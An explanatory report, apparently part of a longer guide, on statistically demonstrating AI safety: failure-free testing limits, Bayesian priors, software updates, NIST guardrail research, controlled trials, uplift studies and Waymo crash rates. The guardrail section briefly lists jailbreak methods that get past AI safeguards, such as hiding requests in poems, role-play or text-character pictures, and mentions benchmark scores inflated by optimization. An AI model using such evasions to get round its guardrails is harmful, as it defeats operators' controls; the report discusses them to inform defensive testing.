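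Even 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing an improvement takes far more, because the cars' death count has to be lower than the human drivers' by more than luck could explain. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would have about 43. That gap of 11 is barely statistically significant, so a fleet that really is 20% safer would have only an even chance of showing it. For an 80% chance, the fleet needs 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer.

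| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

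Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rates much sooner. To draw conclusions about deaths from those rates, it has to assume that its cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because many crashes go unreported and the death rate changes over time. In the US, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

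The fleet of 100 cars is the most dated part of the study. Commercial fleets can accumulate miles much faster, but their passengers and everyone else on the road become part of the test.

### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report mentioned neither of its two predecessors in aerospace. Both date from 1993 and concern the aviation target of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which regulators derived from accident records.

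Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

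The two NASA researchers also examined ways to avoid the long wait. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate from it. For one experimental program, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 bugs, but the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

Another way is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong.

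Testing also can't justify assuming that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

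Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 300,000 hours without an injury, the warehouse robots would therefore have an even chance of injuring someone in the next 300,000 hours, a total that 50 robots reach in 18 months.

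When the target is far longer than the test, the conclusion must rest mostly on prior belief. In one example, an observer watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

Builders of physical structures can often avoid the need for long periods of failure-free operation by testing under extra stress. A shelf that holds 800 kilograms will hold 400. This reasoning doesn't work for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs. A neural network that detects a pedestrian in heavy rain may miss one in sunshine.

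Aviation's software guidance dealt with the problem by calling for good development practice instead of setting a probability for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed, and preferred designs that don't depend on extreme software reliability. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target also needed separate safety mechanisms.

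Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. They denied that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit, though people often cite it that way. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but assessors then have to ask whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct.

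An ordinary test could show that the robot stays within its tolerance of one injury per 100,000 hours. The 1993 arguments apply to the lower rates people want for disasters.

### Using evidence from before the test

If prior belief matters this much, a manufacturer with good evidence from design and verification should be able to use that evidence to shorten the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference allows this, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can honestly supply all of these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when a test has no failures.

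Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states the lowest physically plausible failure rate and how confident they are that the system meets its design goal. Many probability distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable answer. When there have been no failures, this distribution puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the design goal and all of their doubt at the highest acceptable failure rate, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

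Suppose the robot manufacturer is 90% confident that its robots meet the design figure of one injury in 2 million hours. The odds are then 9 to 1 before the test, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Clean hours have to multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes

ln(19/9) ÷ (1/100,000 − 1/2,000,000) ≈ 79,000 hours

That is about a quarter of the 300,000 hours in the simple calculation. If the manufacturer starts with 50% confidence, it needs 310,000 hours, and with 10% it needs 541,000. The method works the same way for cars. Zhao and colleagues set a design goal of one-hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, and one with 10% needs 476 million.

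The saving is justified only if there is good evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar checks have been free of dangerous faults, or on a simple backup that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The robot manufacturer would struggle to defend 90% because the tests with the crouching dummy cast doubt on its design figure.

Prior evidence can't support a claim that the system is better than its design goal. Once people have died, the method also requires far more driving than RAND's calculation does. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

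Estimates of the rate of harm can also be wrong when records are poor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that don't distinguish types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, four logged scanner errors might be four needless stops or four people the scanner didn't detect.

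### How well AI fits the assumptions

These calculations assume independent trials, unchanged software and test use that resembles real use. AI systems often violate all three.

A chatbot developer might run a million test conversations by rewording 1,000 questions. If the model gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound is then 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million. Real models are less consistent than this, so the right bound is somewhere in between, but the number of conversations alone doesn't determine it. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for the successive decisions of a car's safety monitor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the conservative method to tests that may be correlated.

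Shared faults make failures cluster. Suppose the robots' scanner can't detect people against a very shiny floor, and one warehouse in 20 has such a floor. A test in a single warehouse has a 95% chance of missing the fault, whether it lasts 300,000 hours or 3 million. After the robots go on sale, the injuries will be concentrated at a few sites. For a fault like this, exposure should be counted in warehouses rather than hours. To be 95% confident that fewer than one warehouse in 20 has the problem, the manufacturer has to test in 59 warehouses and find it in none.

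Real use can also differ from the test in its mix of tasks. If a chatbot makes dangerous mistakes only on questions about drug doses, and these make up one in 1,000 test questions but one in 50 real ones, the real rate of harm is 20 times the rate in the test. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even an ordinary operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

### What an update does to the evidence

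On a strict view, an update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. The 50 warehouse robots together run for about 16,700 hours a month. If the manufacturer updates them monthly, the hours on any one version can only rule out rates above one injury per 5,600 hours. This limit is 18 times the tolerance, and further years of operation with monthly updates would not lower it.

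A small change can have large effects, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. The strict view may therefore be warranted even when the new version behaves mostly like the old one.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence carries over from an old version of a self-driving system to a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles to show the same for that version. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million.

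The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed to test the old version from scratch because the prior evidence is different. The company had 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, but it has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Miles on the old version can't remove the remaining 20% doubt. If the company could justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, it would do better to test that version from scratch.

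Companies can preserve more of their evidence through updates by keeping a simple safety system separate from the AI and leaving it unchanged. They can also release an update to a few vehicles first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on this kind of staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale supports moving to the next, larger stage.

### The proof NIST reported in June 2026

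Deliberate attacks are a different problem, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. On June 9, 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. According to the announcement, the proof supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating.

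Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The operator's policy defines a set of forbidden prompts. That set is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it. The argument then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem:

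1. Take a large number n and the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
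4. That search program is short. It needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to write down n, which for large n is far fewer than n. It would therefore output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

So no such checker can verify every true statement about forbidden prompts. Vassilev gives a similar theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts.

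His conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. The paper itself defines its forbidden prompts as ones that the policy blocks. The theorem applies even to a guardrail that refuses everything, which no prompt can get past. Such a guardrail would be useless, but the theorem doesn't show that a useful one must let some harmful prompt through.

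The conclusion may well be true anyway. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a request in a poem, a role-play or pictures made of text characters. He also cites a large public competition in which most single attacks failed, but attackers could break nearly every AI agent with enough attempts. This evidence supports NIST's advice better than the theorem does.

The paper also gives no failure rate. Even if every chatbot has prompts that defeat its guardrails, those prompts could be so rare that ordinary users almost never type one. Their rarity would offer little protection against an attacker, who can search for one such prompt and then use it a million times. A million failure-free conversations with ordinary users are therefore very weak evidence of how well a system will withstand attack.

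NIST advises organizations to use "red teams" to search constantly for new attacks, to update the guardrails against whatever the teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks too expensive for attackers. This is sensible, but each update also changes the system, so failure-free hours recorded before the update are weaker evidence of its safety afterward. Adding a rule to a separate filter probably weakens that evidence less than retraining the model does, although even a new filter rule can block a parent's urgent question about an overdose. For each update, the organization should record what changed and which test results still apply.

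## Controlled tests and trials before wide use

In a controlled test, the makers of a system choose the inputs, the users or the setting, so they can produce thousands of difficult situations in a week. Counting injuries in ordinary operation is slower and exposes people to the system while its makers find out how dangerous it is. A controlled test also lets the makers compare the system with whatever people would otherwise use, which they can't do by counting failure-free hours.

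The drawback is that testers learn nothing about the effect of anything they hold constant. The table lists five common designs, from the most controlled to the closest to real use.

| Design | What testers hold constant | What they therefore miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The inputs and the correct answers | How people phrase their requests and what they do with the output |
| Simulation | The model of the world, including how other people behave | Anything the model leaves out |
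| Staged scenario | The event, such as a dummy crouching in an aisle | How often the event happens |
| Test with human participants | The task and the instructions | Real illness, fear, fatigue and long habit |
| Randomized trial in service | The software version, the place and the length of follow-up | Later versions, other places, and slow or rare harms |

### Fixed test sets

A developer could test the hospital dosing assistant on 2,000 past cases for which experts have agreed on the right dose. The test costs little to run, and because the cases don't change, versions can be compared fairly. If the old version gets 40 cases wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, the new one is better on average. The developer can also check whether the old version got any of those 30 cases right, since the update may have fixed 25 errors and introduced 15 new ones.

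Scores on fixed tests can be too high for reasons unrelated to safety. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes two. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or its developer may have optimized for the score until it no longer reflected the intended ability. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for such tests are only beginning to emerge.

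### Simulation and test tracks

A carmaker can simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van 10,000 times, with a different walking speed, light level and distance each time. Engineers can build the scene from scratch or replay sensor recordings from real drives. In a simple replay, the other road users do what they did in the original drive, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the driver behind doesn't react.

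Simulation gives the chance of a crash in a particular situation. To turn this into a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often the situation arises. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 2% of simulated runs of a scene, and is expected to meet that scene once every 50,000 miles. The estimated rate is then one crash every 2.5 million miles. If the scene is three times as common as expected, there will be three times as many crashes as estimated, however realistic the simulator is.

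Engineers validate a simulator by running the same scenes in simulation and in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test, which used a real self-driving car on a closed track in California. About 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

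A simulator this accurate is useful for choosing which scenes to stage on a track, since a false alarm wastes only about an hour. It is less suitable for replacing track tests, because some scenes that looked safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe. The researchers also made few track runs, and good agreement between simulation and track for pedestrians would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate for motorcycles weaving between lanes.

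A track test uses the car's real cameras, brakes and tires instead of a model of them, but the engineers still decide when the pedestrian steps out.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Fixed tests of a chatbot's medical knowledge do not involve patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that makes. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, 2026).

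In the study, 1,298 people in the UK had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, as though they were at home. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three chatbots, based on models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, or to a control group that could use any source.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone identified the right course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to the hospital, in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The chatbot users did no better than the control group.

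Bean and colleagues attribute the gap to communication. The models' answers changed dramatically with the user's wording, for example when someone mentioned that a headache had come on "suddenly". The chatbots also often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart. Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time when it has a full description, that 60% of users give it one, and that 60% of those who get the right answer recognize it. If everyone else fails, the success rate is

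0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 34%

These shares are invented, but they show that neither the users nor the model need to be terrible for the combination to do badly.

The gap is much smaller for the course of action, partly because the models themselves were wrong in more than two out of five cases. The course of action matters more for safety, because someone with a bleed on the brain who goes to the hospital without knowing why is far better off than someone who guesses the condition but stays in bed.

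Even doctors may score lower when using a model than the model does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the failures. Multiple-choice medical questions did not, and neither did simulated users, which developers increasingly use in place of people. Simulation matched reality less well here than it did on the test track.

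The percentages are probably out of date, because the models tested are well behind those available in late 2026, and a newer chatbot may be better at asking about symptoms that the user hasn't mentioned. The participants were also acting. A real patient can feel whether a headache came on suddenly and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened or too ill to read a long answer. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, wants AI systems tested with diverse, real users, much as new medicines go through clinical trials. Unlike a medicine, though, a chatbot may have changed before the results of its trial come out.

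### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried putting the same applications through several kinds of test in its ARIA program. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the program's pilot, for three tasks. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. An application that had to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot stood in for systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalization, and a travel guide called Pathfinder represented the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

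NIST tested at three levels:

- In model testing, it sent each application a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner got eight, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the public exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran for this purpose in September and October 2024.
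- In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose of their own, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that this kind of test can capture what happens in regular use, beyond whether the system gave the right answer.

Trained annotators then judged the conversations. NIST combined their judgments with the testers' own ratings in a Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. The pilot report by NIST (2025) gives scores for three of the applications:

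| Level of testing | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The index is a tree in which each score summarizes the scores below it. In field testing of the meal planner, for example, the annotators' judgments came to 3.56 and the users' ratings to 2.03, for an average of 2.80. The overall score in each column is the highest of the three above it. This is more cautious than an average, which would have given the meal planner 4.16, and good results in two kinds of test would have partly hidden a bad result in the third.

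The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, the opposite of the result in the study by Bean and colleagues, probably because NIST made its prompts awkward on purpose. They included a request for meat "the more raw, the better" and a suggestion to add cheese. Field testers asked about their own diets, so their requests were probably easier. The TV application, however, did worst with ordinary users. A company that ran only one kind of test would have missed the worst result for at least one of these applications.

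Users of the meal planner also rated it higher than the annotators did. The users may not have noticed a problem, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys as evidence of safety.

The annotators found the conversations difficult to judge. In the judgments that NIST calls non-calibrated, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether an application had broken its rules. In the calibrated set, they answered "yes" 49 times and "no" 218 times. These figures do not measure how often violations occur in normal use, because many of the conversations came from people trying to cause violations. NIST also counts it as a violation when an application withholds information it should have given.

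The pilot's scores can't support a claim that any of the applications is safe. The top-level score covers validity and reliability, which NIST's framework treats as a separate characteristic from safety. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each is for a different application and task. It has also yet to add measures of uncertainty, and without them nobody can tell whether the difference between 2.80 and 3.39 is more than chance. Greenberg and colleagues consider such scores better suited to describing models than to comparing them. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification.

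What the pilot contributes is a procedure that others can copy. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type.

### A randomized trial in breast screening

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a system in which AI helps decide how many radiologists should read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

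The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the groups were alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody measured. Differences in the results must therefore come from the method of reading or from chance.

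| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some of these grew after the examination, but readers missed others that were already there. If using AI to let one radiologist do the work of two made screening more dangerous, this rate should rise.

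### The non-inferiority margin

The researchers only had to show that any increase in the interval cancer rate with AI stayed within a limit fixed before they saw the data, called a *non-inferiority margin*. The margin was 20%, so the rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it.

The measured ratio for interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, the margin that the whole interval had to stay under. The data are therefore compatible with a 35% reduction, no change, or an 18% increase, but they are evidence against an increase of more than 20%.

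An ordinary significance test would have been a poor way to show that harm had not increased. Small trials rarely find significant differences, so a company could get a result of "no significant increase in harm" by testing on very few people. With a margin, a small trial fails because its confidence interval is too wide.

The margin is a form of risk tolerance. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is 0.35 per 1,000, or about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether that increase would be acceptable in exchange for saving radiologists' time is a value judgment that no trial can settle. The same data would have failed the test with a 10% margin, so the margin, like any other tolerance, has to be fixed in advance.

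MASAI was large but had few interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without. If there had been 88 in each group, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. With so few cancers, it could pass only if the AI group did noticeably better than the group without AI. For an 80% chance of passing when AI makes no difference, the trial would have needed about 270,000 women in each group, five times as many as it had.

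Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers. There were fewer interval cancers with AI, but if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't make interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it made them rarer.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Lund University notes that most of the additional cancers were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.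 Detecting either kind of cancer raises sensitivity. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor this kind of overdiagnosis.

A system can also work well on average but badly for a particular group. Results were reassuring for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. Sensitivity in this group was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

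The trial's result applies to the software it used, version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. A hospital that installs the newer version can reasonably expect results similar to the trial's, although the comparison between versions did not involve radiologists and the trial did.

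### Measuring uplift

Researchers can use the same design to test whether AI makes people more dangerous. *Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if its users could already grow one with the help of a search engine, but a lot if they couldn't. On November 24, 2026, NIST's AI center, now called CAISSI, released a draft on how to measure uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comments until February 22.

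A basic uplift study randomly assigns people to attempt a task with or without the AI, and the uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored two percentage points higher than doctors without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. The model alone scored far higher than the doctors who used it. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate how much it adds to a person's abilities.

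The uplift a study measures depends on what the control group may use. If its members have no internet access, the measured uplift includes everything they could have found with a search engine. If they can use last year's chatbot, the study measures only the improvement since then, and a series of models could each show a small uplift while the total grew large.

The choice of participants and task also affects the results. Complete beginners may fail with or without the AI, and experts may succeed either way, so neither group would show an effect. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills. They also have to decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. With the safeguards on, the study tests the product as released, but an attacker who found a way past them would get more help than the participants did.

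Uplift studies also need many participants. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the AI and 20% succeed with it. With 20 people in each group, the researchers would expect two successes without the AI and four with it, which is too small a difference to be evidence of uplift. They need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If a study with 20 people in each group finds two successes in each, the uplift could still be as high as 19 percentage points.

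A developer that wants to claim its model gives no dangerous uplift should therefore set a margin, as the MASAI researchers did. Ruling out an uplift of more than five points would take about 570 people in each group, even if the AI gives no help. Recruiting that many trained biologists may be impossible. A small study can still be worth doing, but the developer should report how large an uplift it failed to rule out. The average can also mislead, because an AI that does nothing for 569 people and enables one to make a weapon has an average uplift close to zero.

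### What goes into the residual-risk record

A controlled comparison provides an estimate of how much of the harm is due to the system, which a count of injuries alone can't. A hospital using the software from MASAI could record 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women as the remaining rate of that harm, alongside the rate of 1.76 without AI. It should also record the confidence interval for the ratio, the margin, the software version and the kind of screening program in the trial. If the hospital previously had only one radiologist read each mammogram, it can't tell from the trial's comparison with double reading what difference the AI will make.

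Such an entry is likely to omit slow harms. Radiologists who rely on AI for years may get worse at finding cancers without it, and a hospital would notice only when the software failed. Sánchez describes a possible example in colonoscopy, where doctors' unassisted detection of growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so something else may have caused the fall.

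Trials can miss rare harms because even large ones include far fewer people than wide use would reach. If the AI led to a fatal mistake once in 100,000 examinations, there would more likely than not be no such case among the 53,000 or so women in MASAI's AI group. Even a single case would be hard to attribute to the AI, since radiologists without AI make fatal mistakes too. At the same rate, the software would cause about ten deaths a year in a country that screened a million women annually.

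If a type of harm never occurred in the trial, the hospital should record the 95% upper bound on its rate, not zero. With no cases among 53,000 women, that bound is about one in 18,000.

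## Rates of harm measured in deployed systems

Once a system is on sale, millions of people may use it, and harms too rare to appear in a trial begin to appear in the records. The rate of harm is the number of recorded harms divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Judging whether that rate is good also requires a fair comparison.

The best-documented example is Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It publishes both its crashes and its miles.

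### Mismatched counts and miles

A crash count is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car gets safer. Dividing by the wrong exposure can be just as misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to its figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, which makes the rate too high. The incidents also include near misses and software anomalies, which human drivers don't report to the police. The paper warns about both problems.

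It is a mistake to compare the number of crashed robotaxis per mile with the number of crashes per mile for human drivers. US police reports for 2022 cover 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's own figures count each of its vehicles that crashes, so they should be compared with the second rate. Compared with the first, a robotaxi exactly as safe as a human driver would appear to have a crash rate about 75% higher.

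### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes on surface streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
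|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's crash counts and exclude any uncertainty in the figures for human drivers.

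Results for a single city can look better than they are when few crashes are expected. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. The Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence because Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes there, while human drivers would have had about ten.

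Waymo's researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo also reports from that paper 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

Intersections still account for the largest part of the reduction in injury crashes. In the 2026 data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for human drivers. It did least well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes.

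### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start from police reports and mileage in the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo's cars have driven few miles on them.

They then adjust for place. Suppose that human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is

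0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so the researchers divide the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. NHTSA's estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. The researchers do not make this correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

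Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison can't account for this because mileage data for human drivers doesn't include the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results can't support a claim about driving in snow. Waymo also pools data from every version of its software, so the totals describe an average of past versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

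### An independent analysis

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Removing duplicates, crashes under manual driving and events that weren't road crashes left 736 crashes. The researchers judged that only 159 of them were or might be worth reporting to the police, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

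Over 50 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries is 81% lower (68% to 89%). The paper is a preprint, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo.

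The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its cars use. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% on its own benchmark and about 76% on the IIHS figures. Both show a reduction, but anyone who quotes a percentage for one city should say which benchmark it is based on.

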